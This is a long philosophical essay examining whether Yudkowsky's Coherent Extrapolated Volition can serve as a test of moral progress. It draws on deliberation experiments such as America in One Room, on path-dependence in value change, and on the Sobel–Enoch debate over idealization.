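Suppose the people of a village want to become wiser, and all agree to start by teaching their quickest learners to read so that they can teach the others. The new readers then choose the books and win most of the arguments about what the village should do next. If the villagers had started by helping their shyest members to speak up, different people would have won those arguments. Both plans begin with a real improvement that everyone supports, but they could produce very different villages.

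The same goes for deciding which influences to filter out. If people's present selves decide, they can exclude whatever threatens their views, as a mob in Charleston did in 1835 when it burned abolitionist mail. Yudkowsky gives the decision to CEV, and so to people's extrapolated selves. But those selves will have grown up with whatever influences the filter let through, and someone who has watched trash-talk TV for fifty years may see nothing wrong with it.

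### Boulder and Colorado Springs

An experiment in Colorado shows how much it can matter who people talk with. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, had 63 citizens meet in groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Everyone in a group came from the same city, either Boulder, which is mostly liberal, or Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative.

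After talking, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives were more conservative. Members of each group also agreed with each other more than before. This was true even when they gave their opinions anonymously, so they weren't just saying what their group wanted to hear.

Participants in both cities discussed civil unions with other people and came away with firmer views. But the two cities moved in opposite directions, and at most one of those changes can have been moral progress. If growing together just means changing through discussion, both changes satisfy the condition.

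Fishkin, Siu and colleagues report that Sunstein explains this kind of result in two ways. One is that like-minded people hear an unbalanced set of arguments. Suppose six friends each know two arguments for a new tax and one against it. If their arguments for the tax are all different but they all know the same argument against it, each of them will leave the conversation having heard twelve arguments for the tax and one against, and all thirteen may be good. The other explanation is that people compare themselves with the rest of the group and adjust their opinions to fit in.

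CEV protects somewhat against the lopsided arguments, because people who knew more would also know the arguments nobody in the room had mentioned. It protects less against the wish to fit in, since a person can know every argument about civil unions and still not want to be the only one in Colorado Springs who supports them.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues held a very different kind of discussion, called *America in One Room*. They brought 526 registered voters from around the country to Dallas for a long weekend. They also gave essentially the same questionnaire to a control group of 844 people, who were not invited to discuss anything. The participants talked in randomly assigned groups of about 13, each with a moderator. They received arguments for and against every proposal, and experts with opposing views had checked those arguments. They also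 questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other.

The design addressed both of Sunstein's explanations. The briefing materials made the arguments more balanced, and participants gave their final opinions in confidential questionnaires, so they had less reason to go along with the group.

The researchers focused on 26 proposals on which Republicans and Democrats strongly disagreed. The parties' average positions moved closer together on 22 of them. Before the weekend, 79% of Republicans wanted to make undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States. Afterwards, 40% did. Support among Democrats for a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour fell from 82% to 59%. The control group's opinions hardly changed.

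Balanced discussion didn't always bring the parties to the middle. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while Democratic opposition rose from 58% to 75%. The gap narrowed because Republicans moved further than Democrats in the same direction. On the 21 proposals where the parties had been less divided, they moved significantly closer on only five.

The weekend also somewhat supports Yudkowsky's hope that company can make people nicer. Participants rated how warmly they felt toward each party. Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose by 13 points and Republicans' average rating of Democrats rose by 14, both from about 20. The increases were largest among people who began with the most extreme opinions. The average rating from the ten Republicans with the most extreme answers rose from 5 to 29.

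But the sample contained no undocumented immigrants, because only registered voters could take part. Some participants had undocumented relatives or friends and brought their experiences into the discussion, and opinions became more sympathetic to immigrants. Under Habermas's rules, the undocumented immigrants should have been there to speak for themselves. The results don't show whether their presence would have moved opinion further or provoked a backlash.

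Most of the changes in opinion didn't last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, scored people's views from 0 for the most liberal to 10 for the most conservative. On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but it was back up to 4.01 ten months later. Compared with the control group, the lasting effect on policy views seemed to disappear. (The participants did differ from the control group in how they voted a year later, which the researchers attribute to greater political engagement.)

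This is awkward for the idea of growing up. By the following summer, the participants had lived longer and talked to more people, but many of us would put more trust in what they thought on the Sunday afternoon in Dallas. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues similarly argue that the opinions that count for public consultation are the ones people hold soon after the discussion, because memories fade and people return to their usual friends and news sources. That seems reasonable, but it means we are ranking opinions by the setting in which people formed them rather than by how much time has passed.

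### More recent discussions

Newer studies also suggest that discussion can move people in different directions. In June 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2025) helped hold a similar event with 175 voters from Pennsylvania and a control group of 502. Votebeat (2025) reports that fewer than half of the Democrats at the event initially supported requiring voters to show a government photo ID obtained with proof of citizenship, but 57% did after the discussions.

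Larger online events had more varied results. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) studied two of them, with 6,342 and 1,529 people in the main analysis and participants from 32 countries. The topics were online harm in virtual worlds and rules for generative AI. Disagreement rose on some questions and fell on others, but it consistently fell in the control groups. Goyal and colleagues also cite a review of eighty earlier papers, of which about half found more polarization after discussion and about half found less.

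They argue that we should look at changes in the order of people's opinions as well as how far apart those opinions are. If everyone moves the same proportion of the way toward the average, disagreement falls but the order stays the same, which might just be conformity. If some skeptics and supporters switch sides, people may have reconsidered the question. Discussion changed the order more than answering the survey twice did on 97% of the questions in one event and 93% in the other.

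This is encouraging, but conformity could produce the same pattern. The participants talked in small groups. If everyone had drifted toward their group's average, a mild supporter in a skeptical group could have ended up less supportive than a mild skeptic in an enthusiastic one, and the overall order would have changed without anyone reconsidering the issue.

In a third event, with 617 people from American colleges and universities in 116 groups, Goyal and colleagues compared what people said with how opinions changed. Groups tended to move toward whichever side their members spoke up for. Even people who said nothing on a topic moved in the same direction, though somewhat less strongly. The link was stronger in groups that gave better justifications, which suggests that reasons mattered too. But the researchers didn't control what people said, so they can't show that it caused the changes.

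Li and colleagues studied three-person chats and tried to put at least one supporter and one opponent in every group. On two of the three topics, they couldn't always find enough people on both sides, so some groups were one-sided. The chatbot improved the discussions mainly in the mixed groups. Perhaps thinking about an opponent's reasons helps most when a real opponent is about to reply. But groups weren't randomly assigned to be mixed or one-sided, and most of the one-sided groups discussed money for public broadcasting, so the topic may explain part of the difference.

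### Choosing a setting

A defender of CEV can say that the groups in Colorado didn't really grow up together, since Boulder and Colorado Springs never met. That is a fair objection and a reason to prefer mixed groups. But eight billion people can't all talk in one room. Even in an imagined discussion, someone has to decide who meets whom, who speaks first and what everyone reads beforehand. The experiments suggest that these choices can determine which way opinions move, so the condition needs a rule for making them.

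We can't just choose the settings that produce agreement. People in Boulder agreed more among themselves after talking, and so did people in Colorado Springs. Two parties might also settle on something unjust to a third group that wasn't invited.

Balance is a better rule, but it depends on which disagreements people already have. The proposals discussed in Dallas came from presidential candidates and other policymakers, so the organizers knew which sides to represent. A balanced debate among the Greeks might have covered whether it was better to die gloriously on land or at sea, but not whether a glorious death was worth seeking.

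Requiring every group to be mixed instead would have drawbacks. Servants may not speak freely in front of their employers, and people with an unpopular moral view, such as the early opponents of slavery, may need to work it out among themselves before they can defend it to others. Like-minded groups don't have to become more extreme, either. *The Empty Chair* (2025) cites recent work in which they became less polarized when they had suitable support.

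Perhaps CEV should test many settings and count only the changes that occur in most of them. If people became more sympathetic to refugees whether the setting was Boulder, Colorado Springs or Dallas, the change would be harder to attribute to the company they kept. This would suit the evidential reading, since we generally trust a result more when different methods agree on it. But the list of settings would need limits, because if it included enough rallies led by demagogues, few changes toward kindness would occur in most settings. Anyone who wanted to exclude the rallies would need a reason other than disliking the opinions people form at them.

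## Whether the conditions give one person a single answer

Even after someone has settled what company a person should keep, the four conditions don't specify how much more she should know, whether she should think for another week or another century, or whether she should learn the facts before or after she becomes the person she wishes she were. These gaps wouldn't matter if every way of filling them led to the same values.

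When a reader asked Yudkowsky how the extrapolation would work, he imagined putting new knowledge into a person's mind, having her think for a year, and seeing what her opinion would be after she had grown up for fifty years. These figures were only illustrations, and there is no particular reason to choose fifty. Suppose a woman who supports the death penalty would turn against it in the forty-ninth year and support it again in the fifty-first. Whether she would count abolition as progress then depends on how many years the extrapolation runs.

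Arbital avoids the numbers by asking for as much as possible, including all the arguments and everything the AI knew. That may be enough for a machine, but whether abolishing the death penalty was an improvement doesn't depend on what a particular machine happens to know. We could instead ask for all truths, but this gives an answer only if the person's view approaches a limit as she learns more. The sequence 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ approaches 0, while 1, 0, 1, 0 doesn't approach anything. If each new argument persuaded the woman until she heard the reply to it, and the replies never ran out, there would be no fact about what she would think in the end.

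We might also want her to check her reasoning. Ten copies of her could spend a thousand years looking for a mistake in each step, but a hundred copies might find one that the ten had missed, and their work should be checked too. On the evidential reading, this is an ordinary problem, and she can stop when further checks hardly ever change the result. On the constitutive reading, each stopping point gives a slightly different definition of what is right.

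### Loyalty and fairness

An artificial example shows how much the order can matter. Ruth hires workers for a shipyard. Her loyalty to the people she grew up with has a weight of 0.6, and her concern for fairness to everyone has a weight of 0.4, so when the two conflict, she gives the job to a neighbor.

Suppose she now learns that the families across the river, whom she never hires, are going hungry. This doubles the weight she puts on fairness, from 0.4 to 0.8. The weights now add up to 1.4, so we divide each by 1.4 to make them add up to 1 again, which gives 0.43 for loyalty and 0.57 for fairness.

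Suppose also that she becomes the person she wishes she were, and that this means dropping whatever her stronger ideal rules out. When loyalty is stronger, she drops fairness because she thinks even comparing a stranger's claim with a friend's is a kind of betrayal. She drops loyalty when fairness is stronger, because she then thinks favoring friends is corrupt.

| Order | Start | After one step | After both steps |
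|---|---|---|---|
| Learns about the families, then becomes her wished-for self | Loyalty 0.6, fairness 0.4 | Loyalty 0.43, fairness 0.57 | Loyalty 0, fairness 1 |
| Becomes her wished-for self, then learns about the families | Loyalty 0.6, fairness 0.4 | Loyalty 1, fairness 0 | Loyalty 1, fairness 0 |

Both versions of Ruth started with the same values, know the same facts and have met the same two conditions. One version would end the preference for neighbors, and the other would make it absolute. Her final values are path-dependent, meaning they depend on the order of the changes.

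The order would still matter if a trace of fairness survived instead of falling to zero. If its weight were 0.05, for example, the news about the families would raise it only to about 0.1. The strength of the news matters more. If it multiplied the weight on fairness by less than 1.5, fairness would stay below loyalty, and Ruth would end up loyal in either order. So the order matters when the facts are strong enough to reverse her priorities, which is also when we would most want to know whether the change was progress.

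Real people seldom throw out half their values at once, but the philosophers whose verdicts on the trolley problem changed with the order of the cases showed a mild form of the same thing.

### Picking an order

The obvious repair is to put knowledge first. Ruth dropped fairness without knowing about the hungry families, which is the same kind of mistake Fred made when he asked for the wrong box. She would have decided differently if she had known, so we can discount that decision. This is a good reply to Ruth's case.

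Putting knowledge first doesn't work for everyone, because some knowledge is available only to people who have already changed. Callard's student can't find out what is worth loving in classical music before deciding whether to become someone who loves it. A coward may not be able to learn what courage is like until he has some. The rule also doesn't specify which knowledge comes first. Ruth could hear about the hungry families before or after she hears how her neighbors once sheltered her parents.

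Perhaps Ruth should choose the order herself. Yudkowsky suggests something like this when he says the extrapolation should run as people would wish it to. But if present-day Ruth chooses, her loyalty will influence the choice more, and she may prefer to settle who she is before hearing about strangers' troubles. If we ask an improved Ruth instead, we have to know which one, and that depends on the order we are trying to choose. The loyal Ruth will be glad that she made up her mind early, while the fair Ruth will be glad that she heard about the families in time.

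Yudkowsky's plan allows two orders of evaluation. If humanity's wishes don't cohere under one, the machine tries the other, and if that fails too, the attempt ends. He designed this for humanity as a whole, but if it is applied to Ruth alone, either order gives a definite answer, so the machine would stop after the first and never detect that the other gives a different answer.

### Too many voices

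In a 1994 paper, Sobel raises a related difficulty, which he calls the problem of too many voices. People see things differently at different ages, and full information needn't remove the difference. A fully informed Ruth at twenty might advise her to leave town and see the world, while a fully informed Ruth at sixty might advise her to stay near her family. If her good is whatever her informed self would want for her, we still have to decide which of them to ask.

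Disagreement of this kind is sometimes harmless. Rosati (1995) notes that on these theories a fully informed self may find that several lives tie for best. If Ruth would be equally happy as a baker or a gardener, she can toss a coin. But the informed Ruths of twenty and sixty don't see a tie, because each thinks the other is giving bad advice. We could pick one age and ignore the others, but any choice would look arbitrary. We could hope that the informed Ruths of all ages would agree, but somebody would have to show this.

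Some defenders of CEV reply that all the versions of Ruth should have a say. The AI would model many of them, starting from different ages and developing along different paths. Some would sit in a parliament, where they could vote and make deals. No member would have to live every life, so the proposal also avoids Sobel's objections about amnesia. The deals could be sensible, too. If the younger Ruths care most about travel and the older ones about being near family in a crisis, she could travel and keep enough money for a flight home.

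But a deal is a strange way to find out what is right. The two physicists who disagreed about the electron wouldn't have split the difference. Votes do better, at least on the evidential reading, because a group can be more reliable than its members. If eleven selves each have a 60% chance of being right about a question, and their mistakes are independent, the majority has about a 75% chance of being right. However, Ruth's selves all grew out of the same mind, so they are likely to share their mistakes. If she was brought up to despise the people across the river, adding more selves to the vote won't do much to correct that.

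Voting can also produce cycles. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* points out that a parliament that votes separately on each decision would sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Its delegates represent different people, but one person's selves could produce the same cycle. Suppose one Ruth ranks hiring neighbors first, drawing lots second and hiring the poorest last. A second Ruth ranks lots first, the poorest second and neighbors last. A third ranks the poorest first, neighbors second and lots last. By two votes to one, neighbors beat lots, lots beat the poorest, and the poorest beat neighbors. If the parliament compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, any of the three can win, depending on which two it compares first. Ruth's final values may therefore depend on the order of the votes, even though they no longer depend on the order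 in which she learned things.

Someone also has to choose the members. If most of the lives open to a person would drive him mad, a random selection would give the mad a majority. The parliament's proposers were aware of such problems, but they intended it as a method for estimating what someone values, which only has to be roughly accurate, and not as a definition of what is valuable. The parliament therefore gives little support to the constitutive reading, on which the result of the vote would *make* Ruth's hiring policy right.

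### Several ideal selves at once

Sobel's voices belong to different times, but a person could have several ideal selves at a single moment. Suppose a woman wants good health, close friends and interesting work, and wants above all to protect the environment. With full information and consistent values, she could become a marine biologist on a remote island, a banker who finances solar power, or a saboteur who blows up coal plants. The saboteur might find close friends among the other saboteurs and interesting work in planning the attacks. Some of these selves would loathe each other, but each is a well-informed and consistent development of the woman as she is today.

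Choosing the ideal self closest to the actual one would require a way to measure closeness. The biologist might keep the largest number of the woman's present values, while the banker keeps her strongest ones. It is also unclear why closeness should count for much, since we turned to ideal selves because the actual one is ignorant and muddled.

Another solution is for the woman to look over her ideal selves and appoint one of them, much as she might appoint a trustee. She then has reason to do what that self would want. Thoughtful people make some of their largest decisions in a similar way, as when they turn down a job because they don't want to become the kind of person who would succeed in it.

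This is an attractive account of how to choose a career, but it is much too permissive as a test of moral progress. The woman might look at the saboteur and realize that this is who she has always wanted to be. A Greek would very likely appoint an ideal warrior over an ideal pacifist. Each choice would be correct for the person who made it, only because they made it.

### Galaxy Joe

Even if these problems went away and every route led a person to the same ideal self, he might have trouble recognizing it as his own. Full information wouldn't fit into a human brain. In one thought experiment, a man called Joe who acquires it becomes "galaxy Joe," with a much bigger brain, perhaps the size of a galaxy.

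Galaxy Joe shows Joe the world he would like to create. It is full of tiny mirror-like machines that bounce light off one another in very complicated patterns, which compute something Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe explains that it is a bit like happiness, or abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says that the closest short answer is no. Joe would prefer a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe tells him very seriously that choosing that world would be a terrible mistake.

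Joe can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something wonderful or gone badly wrong. Murphy quotes Sobel, who thinks the limitations that full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. This suggests how full information alone could lead someone astray. Ruth's loyalty, for example, suits someone who can know only a few hundred people well. If she knew everyone in the country as well as she knows her sister, she might stop favoring her neighbors, but she wouldn't have discovered that loyalty was a mistake for someone with an ordinary memory.

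Norlin reports that Rosati shares Railton's demand that a person's good connect with what that person cares about. Galaxy Joe developed from Joe, but that connection is not enough. A dog could in principle develop into a galaxy-sized mind too, and nobody deciding whether to put an old dog to sleep would want to know what that mind thought. Unlike dogs, many people wish to know more and accept that they could be wrong, which gives galaxy Joe some claim to be heard. But when Joe wishes to know more, he probably means something he would recognize as understanding.

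A defender of the evidential reading can say that we often trust people whose reasoning we can't follow. A patient is right to take pills whose chemistry he doesn't understand, because other patients took them and recovered. It is harder to find a similar outcome that Joe could use to check galaxy Joe's moral opinions. He could check how often they agree with his own, but if he relied on that, he would have no reason to consult galaxy Joe.

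### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky expected this kind of trouble and proposed three measures of it, which he called ad hoc. One is *spread*, the variety of possible results, which can have several causes. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your wanting one might depend on a random quantum event, on something fixed that nobody knows, or on a calculation too long for anyone to finish.

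These causes affect a verdict of progress differently. If a single answer exists but we can't find it, we just have to admit that we don't know it. But no single answer exists if a quantum event decides whether Ruth becomes loyal or fair, or if two equally legitimate orders give different results.

*Muddle* is the kind of self-contradiction Huck showed when he would have regretted either choice. Yudkowsky gives muddled wishes less weight, which seems fair, but this doesn't help us choose between the two Ruths, because each has only one value left and so neither is muddled. The original Ruth, who cared about both her neighbors and strangers, was more muddled than either, and many of us would like her better.

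*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain a result to the present person. It is short when she would readily agree with the explanation, and medium in a case like Fred's hatred. At long distance, as with Galaxy Joe's mirrors, she wouldn't even be shocked, because she couldn't understand the result at all. Yudkowsky says he could imagine handing the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but would want a comprehensible reason for doing so. Distance is a good measure of how cautious we should be, but not of how likely the distant self is to be wrong, since a simple prejudice can be very easy to explain.

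When spread and muddle are too great, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to stop and call a programmer rather than guess. A test of moral progress could likewise leave some changes unjudged. A change would count as progress only if every reasonable order and amount of extrapolation led to approval of it, and as decline only if all of them led to condemnation. Both the loyal Ruth and the fair Ruth would stop taking bribes from a contractor whose scaffolding kills workers, since the dead include neighbors and strangers. Stopping would therefore count as progress, while ending the preference for neighbors would be left unjudged.

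A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* argues that a good definition shouldn't settle every case. We would distrust a definition of "bald" if a single hair always decided who counted as bald. Likewise, if a person's informed selves disagree about which of two lives is better for her, perhaps neither is. This is reasonable when only her own life is at stake, but less convincing when she is deciding who gets a job, because other families need an answer.

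Yudkowsky's other safeguard gives distant selves more power to forbid than to command, as in the cheesecake case. The idea is that a ban rules out only one possibility, while a command to do one thing rules out all the others.

When we judge a change in values, though, a ban and an order may come to the same thing. If a distant Ruth forbids people to favor their neighbors, she also orders them to treat strangers equally. We can tell which is the ban only by treating one policy as the default, and that will usually be whatever people already do. A rule that is cautious about acting can therefore favor existing customs.

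### Improvement in rounds

Small steps may offer the best hope of reaching a distant self safely. Yudkowsky's plan takes this approach by letting each slightly wiser self redefine wisdom. He calls the second definition "wisdom-2" and compares the process to climbing a mountain from its foothills without a hook to lift you from above. The process may continue until it reaches a steady state, in which the person would choose the same definition again.

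Nobody has to know in advance who counts as wise, and Joe can now get to know each new Joe before trusting the next. But there may be more than one steady state. Suppose that in each round Ruth decides that whatever matters more to her should matter more still. We can represent this by squaring both weights and rescaling them to add up to 1. The weight on loyalty then goes from 0.6 to 0.69, 0.84, and 0.96, and approaches 1. If she starts just after hearing about the hungry families, when the weight is 0.43, it goes to 0.36, 0.24, and 0.09, and approaches 0. In both cases, Ruth approves of every step and is content where she ends up.

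Yudkowsky admits that different starting definitions may lead to different endpoints, each the best by its own criterion. He doesn't mind, as long as we end up in what he calls a Nice Place to Live. That may be enough for someone building a machine, but calling a place nice requires a standard, which the rounds were supposed to supply.

Small steps can also add up to a large change, as they did for the altruist who approved of every chapter of the novel. If each year's Joe keeps 98% of what the previous year's Joe valued and never regains what he loses, only 13% of the original values remain after a century.

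We could let the first Joe inspect the final result and reject it. Yudkowsky considers giving someone that job, but asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He thinks that much about the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans of 1800, and that something about any really good future is bound to horrify us. A final inspection by the original person would block a great deal of moral progress along with the drift.

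We could trust a series of steps more if the person at the end still accepts her earlier selves' reasons for taking them. Suppose the altruist with the dangerous novel agrees to rest more because exhausted people are bad at helping others. Several chapters later she is an egoist and no longer cares about the reason that led her to take the first step. Callard's student took the class partly because she suspected that the music was worth loving, and she believes this more firmly once she loves it. This test would detect the altruist's drift while allowing the student's change. But it would miss the case of the SS recruit, who suppressed his disgust because the older men told him he would understand in time, and who now thinks he does.

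## Whether the conditions already contain moral values

Most people would say that the SS recruit changed for the worse because he learned to murder without minding it. Someone who relies on the four conditions can't say this, because he would be judging the change by its result. He can say that the older men influenced the recruit in an unacceptable way. But then he needs a rule about which influences are acceptable, and we may suspect that he will choose the rule because it excludes the SS.

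We can state this objection as an argument:

1. The conditions must exclude some ways of changing a person's mind, or successful brainwashing would count as moral progress.
2. Excluding them requires a standard for telling good ways from bad ones.
3. If the standard is moral, it assumes part of the answer we were looking for.
4. If the standard isn't moral, we have no reason to think that the values it lets through are better than the ones it keeps out.

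Suppose the rule is that no change counts if it makes people crueler. This excludes the recruit, but only by assuming that cruelty is bad. Suppose instead that no change counts if it happens during a fever. This rule involves no moral assumption, and it seems sensible because feverish people make mistakes. We know they make mistakes in arithmetic because we can check their sums. To know that they make mistakes about morality, we would need moral answers to check theirs against.

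The fourth step draws on David Hume's point that facts alone never imply anything about what ought to be. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) uses this point against attempts to teach machines values from records of people's choices. Someone who picks one option over another may be acting on a deep conviction or a whim, or may have misunderstood the options, and the record looks the same. CEV would do better because it would work out what the person would pick if they understood, but that is also just a fact about them. Spizzirri adds that we can't get from facts to values by assuming a moral framework and using facts to fill in the details, because the assumption is itself a moral commitment.

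The philosopher Arthur Ripstein, whom Sobel quotes, thinks that we can't choose between the many possible ways of idealizing people without looking at the results, and that judging the results requires an independent standard. Sobel doubts that judging the results always requires such a standard, but gives no argument for this doubt.

Arbital judges CEV partly by its results. Suppose the procedure found no clear sense in which people want to avoid being killed by a machine that turns everything into paperclips. Arbital would take this as a sign that someone had "picked a silly way to construe somebody's volition". That reaction is surely right, but it requires us to know beforehand what a sensible result looks like.

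Arbital's plan for a selfish majority relies on moral values more openly. Suppose 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would want a world where they could own artificial people as slaves. The extrapolated selves of the machine's builders could reject this result, and the machine would then repeat the extrapolation without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. Arbital calls this poetic justice, since people who think it is fine to act unilaterally can hardly complain when others do it to them. Even if they have no right to complain, the filter still favors concern for others over selfishness.

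### Why repair a watch?

We have good reason to want some kind of idealization. If whatever a person disapproves of is wrong for him, he can never be mistaken about morality. The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) points out that this would make moral progress impossible and leave him with nothing to learn. If what is wrong for him instead depends on what he would disapprove of if he knew more, he can be mistaken.

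In "Why Idealize?" (2005), the philosopher David Enoch argues that not everyone can justify this move. If you use a watch to find out the time, it makes sense to repair it first, because the time doesn't depend on your watch and a watch in good repair is more likely to show it correctly. But if the time were *whatever your watch showed*, a watch with a dying battery would be right too, and repairing it would change the time without making the watch more accurate.

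Enoch thinks that people who believe our attitudes make things valuable are in this second position. If glory is good for a Greek because he wants it, we seem to have no reason to improve his wants before consulting them. This is a serious problem for the constitutive reading of CEV, but not for the evidential reading, which treats a person's informed opinion as a reliable indicator of value, just as a working watch is a reliable indicator of the time.

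Sobel reports that Enoch also considers other reasons for idealizing. One is that informed wants give more plausible answers than uninformed ones about what is good for people. Enoch replies that many theories could give plausible answers, and that adjusting a theory until it does is ad hoc. Another is that in everyday life we trust people more when they have a vivid and accurate idea of what they are choosing. Enoch thinks we do this because we assume, rightly or wrongly, that there is a truth for them to find.

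Enoch leaves room for a theory that admits our ordinary idea of value is partly mistaken and offers the closest thing to it that exists. Yudkowsky seems to be doing this. Arbital says that we can't find it written "in the stars or mountains" that murder is wrong, and tries to explain how rightness can exist in a universe made of particles. If he succeeds, the constitutive reading may survive Enoch's argument. However, the conditions would then get their authority from the ways we already settle moral questions, and a Greek city that settled such questions by consulting an oracle could claim equal authority for the oracle.

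### Sobel's ice cream

In his 2009 reply to Enoch, Sobel offers another reason to idealize. In a careful test of which ice cream you like best, the testers would have you clean your palate between flavors, make sure you are equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil whichever comes first. They might also run the test without knowing who is eating what. They can do all this without deciding beforehand which flavor should win.

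The testers are trying to get the facts right about what each flavor tastes like to you. Sobel thinks information does the same for larger choices, such as whether to marry a high school sweetheart, by showing people what they would really be choosing. He also finds it odd to suspect philosophers of rigging their theories this way to guarantee their favorite answers, since the theories leave the decision to a vastly informed judge whose opinions nobody can predict.

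This answers the fourth step of the objection for at least part of the first condition. We can explain why a choice deserves more weight when it is made with an accurate understanding of the options, even though that understanding is not a moral standard. Sobel adds that people don't usually feel that their informed wants belong to someone else. For example, a visitor who asks the locals where to eat doesn't worry that their answers will give him a stranger's desires.

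Sobel's reply covers only what is good for a person, and only idealization that adds information. It gives no reason to reduce Fred's hatred or to have people grow up in better company. The comparison with ice cream is harder to apply to these other changes. We know that toothpaste distorts the taste of ice cream because we know what ice cream tastes like without it. It is less clear which feelings distort our view of a moral question. Most of us would say that hatred does and pity doesn't, but Himmler could have said that pity does.

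In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch replies to Sobel that theories of this kind rarely count all of our actual responses. They favor some responses over others, so their defenders still have to explain why those are the ones that matter.

### Who chooses the procedure?

Defenders of the constitutive reading need a way to choose the rest of the procedure. They could choose it without consulting the person, let him choose it as he is now, or let an idealized version of him choose it.

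Full information is the best candidate for a procedure that ignores the person's own opinions. But someone who knows every fact may still be undecided. A doctor might know exactly what would follow from lying to a dying patient and from telling her the truth, and still be torn between kindness and honesty.

Many philosophers would advise the doctor to adjust his principles and his judgments about particular cases until they fit together, a method called reflective equilibrium. He would still have to decide how much a simple principle should count against a strong feeling about one case. He could favor simplicity because simple theories have often turned out to be true in physics. But if no moral truth exists apart from the result of his own thinking, it is unclear why that success should matter in ethics. The same problem applies to other qualities that philosophers like to give an ideal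 judge, such as empathy and calm. They usually prefer calm judgments to heated ones, but the facts alone don't justify that preference.

Letting the person choose avoids imposing anyone else's ideas on him, but he may be undecided about methods too. He can't use the best method to choose between methods, because he hasn't yet decided which one is best.

It also makes his opinion about methods infallible. Suppose a woman decides to live by the simplest principle that fits most of her moral judgments. She then learns that, under this principle, she should do no more for her own children than for anyone else's. She might accept this or conclude that her method is flawed. Either could be reasonable, but she can't conclude that her method is flawed if her choice of method is beyond question.

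We could ask which method she would choose if she were wiser, but we would first need a method for making her wiser. Accepting any method she would approve of afterwards doesn't help, because the SS recruit also approves of his training.

Perhaps no method has final authority, and extrapolated selves are only advisers. A man who learns that he would become a tyrant if he met all four conditions can reject that self's advice, and most of us would admire him for it. But he is then judging his extrapolated self by his present values, so he is no longer using the conditions to test those values.

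The demand that the conditions contain no moral values may be too strict. Scientists can't justify their methods without using some of them either. As Yudkowsky says about designing the first version of CEV, "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." We have to start with methods that seem reasonable to us and use them to look for their own faults. That is fair, but scientists have an advantage because a bad theory tends to make bad predictions.

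### Two physicists

Yudkowsky's example of two physicists whose figures for the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million shows how people might agree on a method without agreeing on the answer. Arbital mentions a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ grams, which one physicist would consider a thousand times too small and the other a thousand times too large. Arbital suggests that they could instead have a machine follow the rules of probability and prefer simpler explanations. Neither rule mentions electrons, so neither physicist has built his own answer into the method.

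Arbital makes a similar argument about moral disagreement. If Alice wants the machine to follow her extrapolated wishes and not Bob's, she needs support from Carol, Dennis and Evelyn. Before anyone knows how the extrapolations will turn out, she can't give them much reason to prefer hers, since Bob could say the same about his. The obvious solution is to extrapolate everyone's wishes.

This is a good reason for the five of them to accept CEV, but it differs in kind from the physicists' reason. Two children who both want the last slice of cake may agree to toss a coin, but the toss won't show who deserves the cake. The physicists chose experiments because experiments help people find the truth. A television engineer who used the wrong mass for the electron would soon see a very bad picture, but someone with the wrong moral values may never notice a problem.

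The physicists also agree because they are both physicists. If one had taken his figure from a sacred book, he might have proposed consulting it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, argue that no single way of reasoning is acceptable to everyone. Communities have their own norms about which arguments count, and these norms change over time.

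Many communities won't base a decision on a long chain of hypotheticals. Leibo and colleagues think this is partly because such predictions often fail, and partly because a long chain leaves room for self-serving reasoning. Outsiders who can't assess an argument can't tell a real advance in reasoning from a clever rationalization, because in both cases some people accept it and others don't. CEV is a long chain of hypotheticals, so these communities might reject it before learning its result.

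Some ways of reasoning still work better than others. Villagers who examine their dead cattle for disease will lose fewer animals than villagers who look for a witch. Since both groups want their cattle to live, those who look for a witch have a reason to change their methods that doesn't depend on their norms. This supports the conditions insofar as they concern facts. But comparing cattle losses can't settle a disagreement between the villages about how much a stranger's life matters.

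### Advice for a terrorist

Yudkowsky's other argument is about rivals who have little in common, not even a profession. In his story, al-Qaeda members are programming a superintelligence. They want to destroy Israel and the United States and make women subordinate to men. But they are unusually careful, and afraid of ruining the future of Islam through a mistake they can't see.

One of them suggests asking what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew who was building the same machine. A second says he should study the Qur'an and put it into practice. The others object that he would never listen, and that he might misread the Qur'an if he did. They need advice that could correct mistakes as deep as his, and they could persuade him to take it by pointing out that he would want them to follow it too.

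Yudkowsky thinks that each side would recommend the four conditions to the other, along with including everyone in the extrapolation.

If this works, people with violently opposed values can accept the conditions, which suggests that the conditions don't favor either side's values. But the terrorists accept them partly because they expect to win. Only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they ask for an extrapolation that they think goes far enough for everyone else to come to agree with them. Yudkowsky says elsewhere in the paper that he doesn't want them to discover that "we'll all end up as atheists", because they might then be tempted to interfere. An agreement that depends on neither side knowing the result may be a good way to prevent a fight, but it is weaker evidence that both sides consider the method right.

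Leibo and colleagues criticize the story for implying that moral disagreements result only from misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our better selves would reject. In their retelling, the atheist and the fundamentalists discover that they agree on a single extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky is more hesitant. He says he doesn't know whether such careful rivals would still have something to fight over, and thinks they could agree not to care about the answer as long as none of them knew it.

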